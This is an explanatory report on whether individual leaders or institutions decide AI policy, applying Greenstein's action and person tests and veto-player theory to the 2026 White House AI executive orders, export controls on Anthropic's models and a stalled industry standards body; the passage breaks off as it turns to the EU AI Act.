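# Do individual leaders or institutions decide AI policy?

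## What it means for a person or an institution to decide AI policy

AI policy consists of the rules, government decisions and company commitments that shape how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, where companies build the most capable models, much of it since 2025 has come from the White House through presidential orders, licences for chip sales and a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies. Congress, the courts, the states and company boards also have power over these matters. Observers disagree about whether a few individuals now decide AI policy or the offices and procedures around them still do. The answer affects, for example, whether someone who wants AI models tested for safety should try to persuade a president or draft a statute.

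A president's signature on an executive order doesn't show whether the president shaped every line or would have signed any draft, though it is the most visible evidence of who decided the policy. President Donald Trump, for example, signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026. An executive order is a directive from the US president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. In *By Executive Order*, the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige examined more than 500 such orders from the 1930s onward, along with over 200 that officials negotiated but no president issued. Agencies had proposed the vast majority, and resistance inside the bureaucracy could stall or stop an order that a president wanted. In the usual process, described in Kevin Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021), a legal overview for Congress, an official writes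 a draft, the White House budget office circulates it, other agencies comment, often through three rounds, and Justice Department lawyers review the result. Presidents seldom take a direct part in the drafting.

In *Pluralizing the Executive*, the legal historian Noah Rosenblum concludes from Rudalevige's book that rule by presidential will is largely a fantasy. That seems right for the typical order, but orders on AI may not be typical. Richards also notes that presidents face no legal penalty for skipping the procedure, and that some have skipped it for significant orders. The June order replaced a version whose release Trump had cancelled in May, as Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). So the general finding about signatures cannot establish who decided a particular order.

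### Terms

In this report, an institution is a set of rules, offices and procedures that assigns powers and remains in place when the people holding them leave. Congress, courts, agencies and company boards are all institutions. A leader is a person at the top of a government or company, or an adviser with direct access to that person, who can make or block a decision. The presidency is an institution and the president is a leader, so asking whether "the president" decided something means asking both whether the powers of the office mattered and whether it mattered who held it.

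Discretion is the range of choices that rules and circumstances leave to the person in a post. Often an institution has given them that discretion. When Congress passes a law that lets officials grant or refuse licences as they see fit, a later decision that looks personal depends on Congress's choice to allow it.

Durability is how long a decision stays in force once other bodies respond or the person who made it leaves. It needs separate attention because a bold decision can be short-lived. According to *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (Kennedy and Rudalevige, 2025), scholars once used the number of executive orders as a rough measure of presidential power, and now ask whether agencies carry the orders out at all.

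Under personal rule, outcomes depend more on the leader's preferences, and on access to the leader, than on procedure. Wide discretion is not enough to make rule personal, because an official who has it may still publish criteria and apply them equally to everyone. In June 2026, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described something closer to personal rule: case-by-case interventions with few published standards, which left companies dealing with personalities as much as with policy. That is a reporter's characterisation, and testing it requires a more precise definition of what it means for a person to matter.

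### Greenstein's two tests

In *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967), the political scientist Fred Greenstein separated two claims that people tend to merge when they say that an individual made a difference.

The action test, which Greenstein called "action dispensability", asks whether the outcome would have been different had the decision not been taken. The person test, his "actor dispensability", asks whether a likely alternative holder of the same post would have decided differently. A decision can pass the action test and fail the person test. Suppose a president signs a popular AI bill that would die without a signature. If any plausible president would have signed it, an explanation of the law has to include the office and the politics of the moment, but it can leave out the president's character. Greenstein specified in a footnote that only the actor's personal characteristics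 are dispensable, since somebody still has to act. As a rough test, he recommended imagining how the other available actors would have performed in comparable circumstances.

Greenstein expected single actions to count for more where the situation is open to change, where the actor is well placed, and where the actor is skilled. He warned that it is circular to argue that a situation was open to change because one person changed it. An analyst who says that the president was free to remake chip export policy therefore needs separate evidence, such as the text of the export law. Greenstein also noted that skilled actors can alter their own surroundings, by appointing allies or rewriting the rules of their post, so an analyst who takes those surroundings as given will understate what the person did.

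The person test depends heavily on the choice of alternative. For a US president in 2026, the alternative might be the opponent defeated in 2024, another politician of the same party, or the vice president, and the result could differ for each. For a chief executive, it is whoever the board would probably have hired instead. No one observes what the alternative leader would have done, although studies of leaders who died in office come close. An analyst of a single case can at best name the alternative before looking at the outcome and say how the verdict would change with a different one.

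### Why the two effects are not shares

Both people and rules can go through the same kind of comparison. Write P(outcome | person) for the probability of an outcome given that a certain person holds the post. Then:

Effect of the person = P(outcome | this person) − P(outcome | likely alternative), with the rules held fixed.

Effect of the rule = P(outcome | this rule) − P(outcome | alternative rule), with the person held fixed.

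In a hypothetical case, President A wants AI developers to be required, within a year, to submit new models for government testing. President B, the likely alternative, does not. One possible rule lets the president impose this requirement by order, while another requires a vote in Congress.

| Probability that testing becomes compulsory | President A | President B |
|---|---|---|
| The president can impose it by order | 90% | 20% |
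| It takes a vote in Congress | 15% | 5% |

Suppose that A is in office and the first, permissive rule applies. Replacing A with B lowers the probability from 90% to 20%, so the person's effect is 70 percentage points. Keeping A and changing the rule lowers it from 90% to 15%, so the rule's effect is 75 points. These effects add up to 145 points, so they can't be shares of one total. They overlap because most of the probability requires both A and the permissive rule. Moving from the bottom right cell to the top left adds 85 points. Changing only the president would add 10 points, and changing only the rule would add 15. The remaining 60 appear only when both change.

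The size of a person's effect also depends on the rule in force. Under the second rule, A and B differ by just 10 points. Someone who studied a country with that rule would correctly conclude that presidents hardly matter there, even though they matter enormously under the first rule.

Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem when they ask what fraction of a disease to attribute to each cause. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures that no person has at once. They account for 16.7% and 37.5% of cancers when calculated separately, which sums to 54.2%, but for 44.5% when calculated together. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses a further distinction, drawn by the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins, between excess cases, which would not have occurred in the period without the exposure, and etiologic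 cases, in which the exposure played some causal part. Similarly, a president may be the actual cause of a testing rule that Congress would have passed six months later anyway. Whether that president "made a difference" depends on whether six months matter, and they might in a field where companies release new models every few weeks.

In *Great Men*, the leadership scholar Barbara Kellerman calls the old debate over individuals and circumstances artificial and argues that context matters as much as leaders do. Her first claim holds up well. The second has no definite meaning until we specify which leader, which alternative and which change of context are being compared.

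Real comparisons are also messier than the table. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examines the Chief AI Officers Council, which coordinates AI use across US agencies and kept its form while its members changed. Its work centred on managing risk under President Joe Biden and on speeding adoption under Trump. The paper reports that 89% of the Trump-era members had previously worked in government, against 19% of the Biden-era members. But the researchers coded Biden's members by the job they held before joining and Trump's by the job they hold now, which makes the gap less telling. The White House had also rewritten the guidance that the council works under, so the rules changed as well as the members. The council's purpose did change, but the study cannot isolate how much of that change came from its members.

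### Who formally holds which powers

The first of the US president's three main instruments is the executive order, which has legal force only if it rests on the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, gave agencies deadlines of 30 and 60 days for a list of tasks. It offered developers a voluntary framework through which they could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. Under the order's own terms, the section on that framework cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing, and the whole order is subject to existing law and to funding from Congress. A September 2026 order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but it could not change the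 definition of AI in a statute, as Hindustan Times explained in *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*.

Export controls, the government limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad, give the president and agencies far more discretion. In the U.S. Code, Congress exempted most export-control work from the general law that makes agencies consult the public on new rules and lets courts review their actions. The president must notify two congressional committees before amending the regulations, but does not need their consent. Procurement is the third instrument, because a buyer as large as the federal government can set terms that no regulator has imposed. Denford and colleagues put the potential value of federal AI contracts at $91.8 billion in 2026, up from $4.6 billion in 2024, with the Defense Department accounting for about $90 billion.

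Congress can bind private companies by a general law, which none of these instruments can do. It also controls spending and can cancel the legal effect of orders that rest on power it delegated. The president is a veto player in legislation, meaning someone whose agreement is needed to change policy, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override. The majorities that Democrats won in November 2026 fall well short of two-thirds. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

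Courts rule on whether an order has a legal basis only after someone sues. They follow a scheme Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, in which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act contradicts what Congress has decided.

States can pass their own AI laws unless federal law overrides them, which lawyers call preemption. A trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Over the following year, the federal government tried to override such laws with an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), also in Broadband Breakfast, points out that none of these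 is a statute, and opponents dispute whether anything short of a statute can override state laws.

The European Union spreads its powers more widely. The European Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers must both agree to them, as they did with the AI Act in 2024. The Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other uses. In China, the Communist Party sets the direction, partly through commissions that Xi Jinping chairs. The State Council and its ministries issue regulations, the Cyberspace Administration writes and enforces most rules for public AI services, and the National People's Congress passes statutes, which Chinese courts cannot strike down.

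A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. But a chief executive who holds most of the shareholder votes can replace the directors, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta through his special shares. Anthropic instead gave the power to elect a majority of its board to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

An analyst can use a list of formal powers to decide where to look, but the list can still be misleading about who decided. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on November 12, 2026. Five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By November 23 it had reinstated him, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, according to Lau and colleagues. Neither man had any legal power over the appointment. But Nvidia had also lost roughly $1 trillion in market value, and the directors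 would have felt that pressure under any president.

### Three kinds of outcome

"AI policy" covers the statutes, regulations, orders and licences that governments adopt, the AI systems that companies build and release, and the agreements that states make with each other. A leader may have a large effect on one of these and almost none on another.

Rules can change without a change in company conduct, or the reverse. The Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, after the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped as of that month. The decision was a major change in the rules but had not yet led to any deliveries, since a sale also requires a willing seller, a willing buyer and an importing government that allows it.

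The accord of September 2026 is the reverse case, an attempt to change company conduct without a rule. Executives of six companies promised internal controls, outside audits and review by a committee of each board. Trump called the text "morally binding", but it carries no penalties, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that he has encouraged the industry to police itself. The accord's effect therefore has to be judged by what the companies test, delay or withhold.

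A US president acting alone can negotiate and announce an understanding with a foreign leader, but a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Leaders have the most discretion in announcing an agreement. Enforcing its terms against a company usually requires a domestic law or regulation, or an existing government power such as export licensing.

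## The view that a few people now decide

Many people who follow AI policy in Washington think that a handful of individuals now decide it. Much of their evidence comes from an executive order that Trump was due to sign on May 21, 2026. He called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying in, and signed a slightly weaker version on June 2. Between those dates, two legal scholars, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), put the view most sharply in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. A Washington saying holds that policy is personnel, meaning that a government does what its appointees want. Frazier and Rozenshtein added that "policy is also personal". They wrote that as long as the administration was open to "policy by phone call", its course on AI would depend on the last person the president had spoken to.

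Frazier and Rozenshtein thought disorganised personal rule was only part of the explanation. Officials disagreed about how far the government should test frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and they had no reliable procedure for settling the disagreement. Dropping the order would not keep the government out of AI. Officials would still get access to new models through back channels, on terms they chose case by case, an arrangement that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had called "opaque and essentially lawless". In Frazier and Rozenshtein's version of the view, individuals decide because Congress has left them room to, and the remedy is legislation.

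In its June account of a "shadow AI policy", Axios likewise found that Congress had stalled ahead of the midterm elections and that export controls, voluntary testing and procurement guidelines were serving as national rules. That summer, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established protocol, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. By October both companies were asking the administration each week to approve new users of their most advanced models, which an article in Hindustan Times called licensing in all but name. Janet Kelly, an advocate quoted in the article, thought the informality was deliberate, because the White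 House did not want to write a rule book that the next administration could misuse.

The neuroscientist Nicholas Wright makes a more general argument in *Why powerful individuals are dominating politics*, published by Engelsberg Ideas. He observes that individual leaders have recently gained power at the expense of institutions in the world's five most populous countries. He argues that institutions rely on procedures made for normal times, which become less useful when circumstances change fast. Societies then turn to people who can act quickly, as the Roman Republic did when it appointed dictators and as Americans did under Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt. AI policy seems to fit this pattern, but Wright doesn't count the crises in which power stayed dispersed, so his examples cannot show how consistently the pattern holds. He also points out that Churchill never overruled his military chiefs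 during the Second World War, which suggests that a powerful leader can work through institutions instead of replacing them.

Some of these leaders say they have too much power. In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had elected him and Sam Altman of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he favoured regulation (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). In February 2026 he told a podcast that power in the industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that who ended up running the companies was partly random (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

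Amodei's remarks establish that a few unelected people hold important posts, but not that it matters which people hold them. If anyone likely to run Anthropic would have built and released much the same models, its chief executive could have great power and still fail the person test. The randomness Amodei describes supports the view only if the people who might have held these posts instead would have chosen differently.

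### The order of May 2026

The order grew out of officials' alarm at the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April. Late that month the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office led by Sean Cairncross, began consulting OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which commented on the wording and said what they would not accept. According to a source cited in TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), a summary of reporting by Politico, the order never went through the inter-agency process. But Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating its language. Both accounts can be true if the departments negotiated informally, outside the usual rounds of comment. Those rounds might have revealed the later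 objections before the day of the signing.

Trump's advisers had split into three loose camps. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, wanted the lightest regulation. He had been the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March, when he left to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers. His main ally inside the White House was Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, which they feared could end up in China. Chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a middle position, favouring a voluntary arrangement that would give the government a first look at new models.

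These alliances cut across offices. Baasch's superior, Kevin Hassett, had publicly suggested that the government might review AI models as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs. Other officials walked the remark back, as Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported, and Wiles responded that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers. Cairncross and Bessent had worked for the same order, but they clashed in June over how large a part the Treasury should play, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). By then Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, previously out of favour, had become central to AI policy by signing the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic. Influence moved quickly between people, but Lutnick could sign that letter only because he ran the department that administers the controls.

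The individuals can also be seen as spokesmen for larger groups. Serena Booth, a computer scientist quoted in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026), attributed the reversals to fractures within the administration. Republicans outside it were divided too. Days before the planned signing, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged Trump to require testing and approval of powerful models. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 79% favoured government testing before release.

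The draft, which appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, was far milder than what Bannon wanted. Most of it directed agencies to strengthen the government's own cyber defences. A shorter section directed them to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the two would choose together. The draft also contained the clause against compulsory licensing that the June order kept.

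Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they favoured the voluntary system. Others in the industry wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to the Politico report *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited company leaders to a signing the next afternoon. Sacks had taken part in a review of the order that week, and officials believed he would support it, but on Wednesday night he began to raise concerns.

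### Who stopped the signing

Trump himself said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Sources gave reporters several accounts of how he reached that position.

According to Politico, a senior White House official said that Sacks "derailed" the order by calling the president on Thursday morning without telling anyone, including his own staff. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory. The official seems to have been on the side that lost that day, and so had a motive to blame an outsider. But Wiles, too, told others that Sacks had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal story from September carried by Hindustan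 Times.

The Washington Post reported that three men had persuaded Trump by telephone not to sign the order: Sacks, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Semafor named the same three and added that they found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk called the Post's story false. He said he still did not know what was in the order and Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Meta likewise said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards. The dispute is about the sequence of events within a few hours, and no public record settles it.

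A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* gave a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because several invited chief executives could not come at such short notice.

Greenstein's tests give different results for Sacks's call under each of these accounts.

If Politico's main account is right, the call passes the action test, because without it Trump would have signed the 90-day version that afternoon. The person test compares Sacks with another possible co-chair of the advisory council, a post with no formal say over executive orders. An academic scientist in the post would probably not have called. It is harder to show that Sacks mattered when he is compared with someone who shared his opinions, such as Baasch. But Baasch already worked in the White House, and the order still got as far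 as an invitation to the signing, so holding those opinions was evidently not enough to stop it. Sacks could also get Trump to take his call and change his mind, more because of their relationship than because of his post. The call therefore probably passes the person test too, and the case comes close to personal rule.

The result is less clear if Musk and Zuckerberg also called beforehand. Any two of the three calls might have been enough, so no single call would have been necessary, even though Trump would have signed if nobody had called. The three men would then pass the action test as a group, but each may fail it individually. If both denials are true, this account is the same as Politico's.

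If Trump's dislike of regulation was instead the main cause, he might have balked at the text without anyone's prompting, and the call would fail the action test. This is hard to reconcile with his staff having sent out invitations the day before. A White House official had also told reporters early in May that any announcement would "come directly from the president", according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), so Trump probably had some idea of what was planned. A combination of the two accounts is more plausible, in which Trump was never keen on the order and Sacks gave him a reason to act on his doubts. The call would then pass the action test, but another adviser whom Trump trusted might have had the same effect. Trump would have mattered most, since a president who wanted the order could have listened to Sacks and signed it anyway.

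The guest list might explain a postponed ceremony. It doesn't explain why Trump criticised the text, or why the text then changed.

### The order of June 2026

One objection to this view is that the aides whom Sacks had surprised got their order within two weeks. Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross worked to revive it, and executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off a decision forever. Officials worked through the weekend. On Monday, June 1, Wiles and Bessent met at the White House with Sacks on the phone, and Trump approved the order that night, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Aides finished the text on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed it in private. Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive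 Order* (2026) that Sacks won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

The objection refutes the claims that whoever calls last gets their way and that technology investors control the president. It also shows that part of what Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote a week earlier is out of date, namely their fear that the country would meet the next threat with no plan. It is weaker against the idea that a few people decide. Access to the president still mattered, though it could work for the order as well as against it. The order came back because three senior officials wanted it and could get the president to discuss it, while some people in the industry still thought on Tuesday morning that negotiations were going on.

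The institutions contributed most of the wording. A comparison of the leaked draft with the order in the Federal Register shows that the text changed little in the twelve days.

| | May draft | Order signed on June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a model goes to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Clause ruling out compulsory licensing | Present | Present, in the same words |
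| Who decides which models count | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
| Commerce Department's part | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of that institute |
| Time allowed to design the framework | 60 days | 60 days |

The remaining differences are stylistic, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government". Lawfare's Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the two texts nearly identical.

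This comparison corrects some of what people said about Sacks's influence at the time. A source told Axios that he had secured the shorter window, a voluntary framework and a scope limited to advanced models, and that he and Baasch had pushed for the clause against licensing. Only the shorter window is new in the June text, and the rest was already in the May draft that he helped to stop. He may have won those provisions earlier, or defended them in late May against officials who wanted a compulsory system, but his call on May 21 did not put them there. The May draft's ban on new licensing also fits poorly with his stated fear that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory. On June 2, NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quoted him citing the same ban in the June order as reassurance on that point.

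The remaining change is the cut from 90 days to 30. Sacks wrote in a post that it was a "game changer" because it let companies take part without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). The change is small on paper, since both figures are upper limits in a voluntary scheme and a company could offer ten days under either. Sacks has a better case if companies come to treat the limit as the expected period. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson's observation that companies had recently released six models in three months, and at that pace a 90-day wait would be a serious handicap. Before Sacks rang the president, however, industry officials had already asked for a limit of 14 days, and the final figure is nearly four-fifths of the way from the draft's 90 days to theirs. The cut may therefore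 owe as much to them as to him.

The other substantive change, adding the Commerce Secretary, looks like the work of a department. Officials had been fighting over who should test models, and Commerce wanted to keep the lead that its testing centre had given it. None of the reported calls were about this change.

Neither version of the order limited the discretion of the NSA director. In *Trump killed his own AI order*, O'Brien (2026) interviewed Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who worried that an administration could use that power against companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic. For someone with that worry, the quarrel did not change the most important provision in the order.

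### The stalled standards body

The next proposal to reach Trump was more ambitious and fared worse. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms, with funding from the industry and supervision from the government. AI companies would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of testing before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Independent experts would hold most of the board's seats.

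Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration and rival companies, and he said the response from officials was very positive. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. According to Fortune (2026), the design was the kind most likely to win Trump's approval because it was at arm's length from the government, began as a voluntary scheme and cost taxpayers nothing. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

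Other industry leaders praised the plan in public, though some wanted a different design. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a dangerous model from its first day, while Altman proposed a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies. Musk called Hassabis's framework thoughtful and "a good starting point for discussions", according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

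By September the plan had stalled. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had each spoken against it to Trump. The three were concerned about who would sit on the body and thought it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up. Musk's reported objections need not contradict his public comment, since he may have welcomed the starting point but disliked where it led.

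The action test is harder to apply here than in May. Then, the White House had a finished text and a set time for the signing, so it's fairly clear what would have happened without an intervention. Here, the proposal was still under review, and the president's own aides had mostly failed to convince him that AI had serious downsides. He might have turned it down anyway. The three executives also had some power over the plan that did not depend on access to the president. Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies develop advanced models, and a voluntary body could not have tested any they chose to withhold.

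On the person test, the reported objections sound like the companies' as much as the men's. Anyone running Meta might object to a regulator that three competitors could dominate. A different chief executive would probably have agreed, but might not have been able to tell the president in person.

The two episodes suggest that access alone does not explain who wins. Wiles, Bessent and other officials were meeting almost daily to discuss AI, and they still lost to executives who spoke to Trump occasionally. The episodes also differed in how far the industry agreed. In June, according to WIRED's sources, Trump signed because he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window. Industry leaders were openly split over the standards body by the time he had to choose, and some officials complained to companies that they could not build a consensus while chief executives kept contacting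 him directly. Perhaps Trump approves what most of the industry will accept and otherwise leaves things alone. In that case, the callers matter mainly because they show him where the industry stands, and the decision follows his own preference. Two cases are too few to distinguish this from the simpler explanation that the callers persuaded him.

That September, after some lawmakers and AI executives called for a coordinated slowdown, Trump declared that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later he telephoned a live recording of the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Huang, who was on stage, took the call. Taken literally, his statement about regulation means that the safety of AI depends on who wins each presidential election. The accord that the White House reached with AI companies later that month was less absolute, and stated that it might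 eventually make sense to turn its terms into laws or regulations.

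## The view that institutions still decide

People who think institutions still decide AI policy can accept most of the reporting on calls to the president. On this view, Sacks could delay an order by twelve days, but he and Trump were both working within limits that Congress had set. The argument draws on two explanations from political science, one of why large changes are rare when many people have to agree to them, and one of why policies become harder to reverse as they age.

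### How veto players limit change

The political scientist George Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, starts from the existing policy and identifies the veto players, the actors who must agree before it can change. For a US statute, these are normally the House, the Senate and the president. A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo.

Suppose a country has no compulsory testing of AI models and is considering a rule that would give the government a number of days to test each model before release. Each player has a favourite number and prefers whatever comes closest to it. A president whose favourite is 60 days would accept anything from 1 to 119 days, because each is closer to 60 than zero is. The table adds the other players one at a time.

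| Player added | Favourite number of days | Rules that can now pass |
|---|---|---|
| President | 60 | 1 to 119 days |
| House | 40 | 1 to 79 days |
| Senate | 15 | 1 to 29 days |
| A committee that must clear the bill | 50 | 1 to 29 days |
| A second committee, which wants no testing | 0 | None |

Adding the first committee makes no difference. Its preferred policy lies between the Senate's and the president's, so it will accept anything that both of them accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". The result therefore depends on how far apart the players are, not only on how many there are. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2025 and 2026, and a perfectly disciplined party would have amounted to a single veto player. Tsebelis treats the United States as having three even under one party, because American parties are seldom that disciplined. This helps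 explain why Congress passed no general law on AI in those years.

It also matters who writes the proposal. With the president, House and Senate as the players, a president who could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would propose 29 days, while a Senate with the same right would propose 15, and neither could get 60. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) compares institutions to shells, whose results depend on who occupies them. His theory predicts how far policy can move much better than it predicts the direction, so someone can accept it without thinking that leaders are interchangeable.

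Some of Tsebelis's evidence comes from Europe. In practice, any government could block a law in the EU's Council of Ministers until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. But the governments had changed the voting rule because they wanted a single market, so some of those laws would probably have passed anyway.

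### Path dependence

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers Margaret Levi's definition of path dependence, in which a country that has started down a track finds it very hard to turn back. This is narrower than the way political scientists often use the term, which means little more than that history matters. He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second rises from one half to two thirds. By the time the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more red ball changes the chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The early draws largely determine the proportions at which the urn settles.

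A law can work in a similar way. Once companies have hired compliance staff and rewritten contracts to meet a rule, they have less to gain from its repeal, and some will want their competitors to bear the same cost. So a rule already in effect should be harder to reverse than one that has passed but not yet started. This also gives some support to people who emphasize individual leaders, since a leader who acts before anyone has adapted could have a large and lasting effect.

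### Personal rule as a product of delegation

The best institutionalist reply to the stories about phone calls is that a president can decide AI policy by phone only because Congress has delegated broad powers and has not written an AI law. One example is the order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, which offers developers a voluntary testing framework. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order invokes no statute, and argues that courts would quickly have stopped a compulsory scheme without a statutory basis. One source credited Sacks and Baasch with the order's clause against compulsory licensing, but if that argument is right, Trump had no power to impose such licensing anyway.

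Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control powers delegated by Congress to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The administration was worried about similar models in both cases, but it could only invite companies to cooperate in the first because Congress had not enacted the legal authority to compel them, as it had in the second.

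Congress also finds it hard to take back powers it has delegated. Tsebelis argues that when many players must agree on a new statute, they will rarely manage to overrule a court's reading of an old one. He cites the US Supreme Court's decisions on school desegregation as a change that the courts made because legislators could not. Overruling a president who uses delegated powers would be even harder, because the president is one of the players who would have to agree to the new statute.

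In *America’s AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, MacCleery (2026) argues that Congress has left AI to the president because of a loss of democratic capacity over decades. She says the end of effective limits on political spending made both parties dependent on the same donors, and cites an analysis which found that 300 billionaires and their families gave 19% of all contributions in the 2024 federal elections. Biden chose executive action because Congress was gridlocked. MacCleery thinks his policy was a decent start but "written in sand", and that it used up time that could have gone into legislation and gave Congress an excuse to do nothing. This resembles Pierson's urn because each use of executive power makes the next one more likely.

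Donors' influence cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress also failed to pass the override of state AI laws that much of the industry wanted. Disagreement among veto players explains both failures. MacCleery's argument is more useful for explaining which proposals receive serious consideration.

If institutionalists credit institutions both when they restrain a leader and when they don't, no event could count against the view. To make it testable, institutionalists have to predict that leaders without delegated powers achieve less than leaders who have them, and that policies change less when more veto players protect them.

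The voluntary framework is a difficult case for the prediction about delegated powers. Developers can formally ignore the government's concerns and release a model, but the Brennan Center observes that they know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they do. Such threats are credible partly because of powers that Congress delegated, as Anthropic had just discovered. But no statute determined which company the officials would threaten, or over what issue. The outcome required both a permissive rule and a person who wanted to use it, as with the hypothetical Presidents A and B, and the reply accounts for only the rule.

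### The EU AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of whether veto players protect a policy, because powerful people on two continents wanted to delay it. The Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, were due in August 2026.

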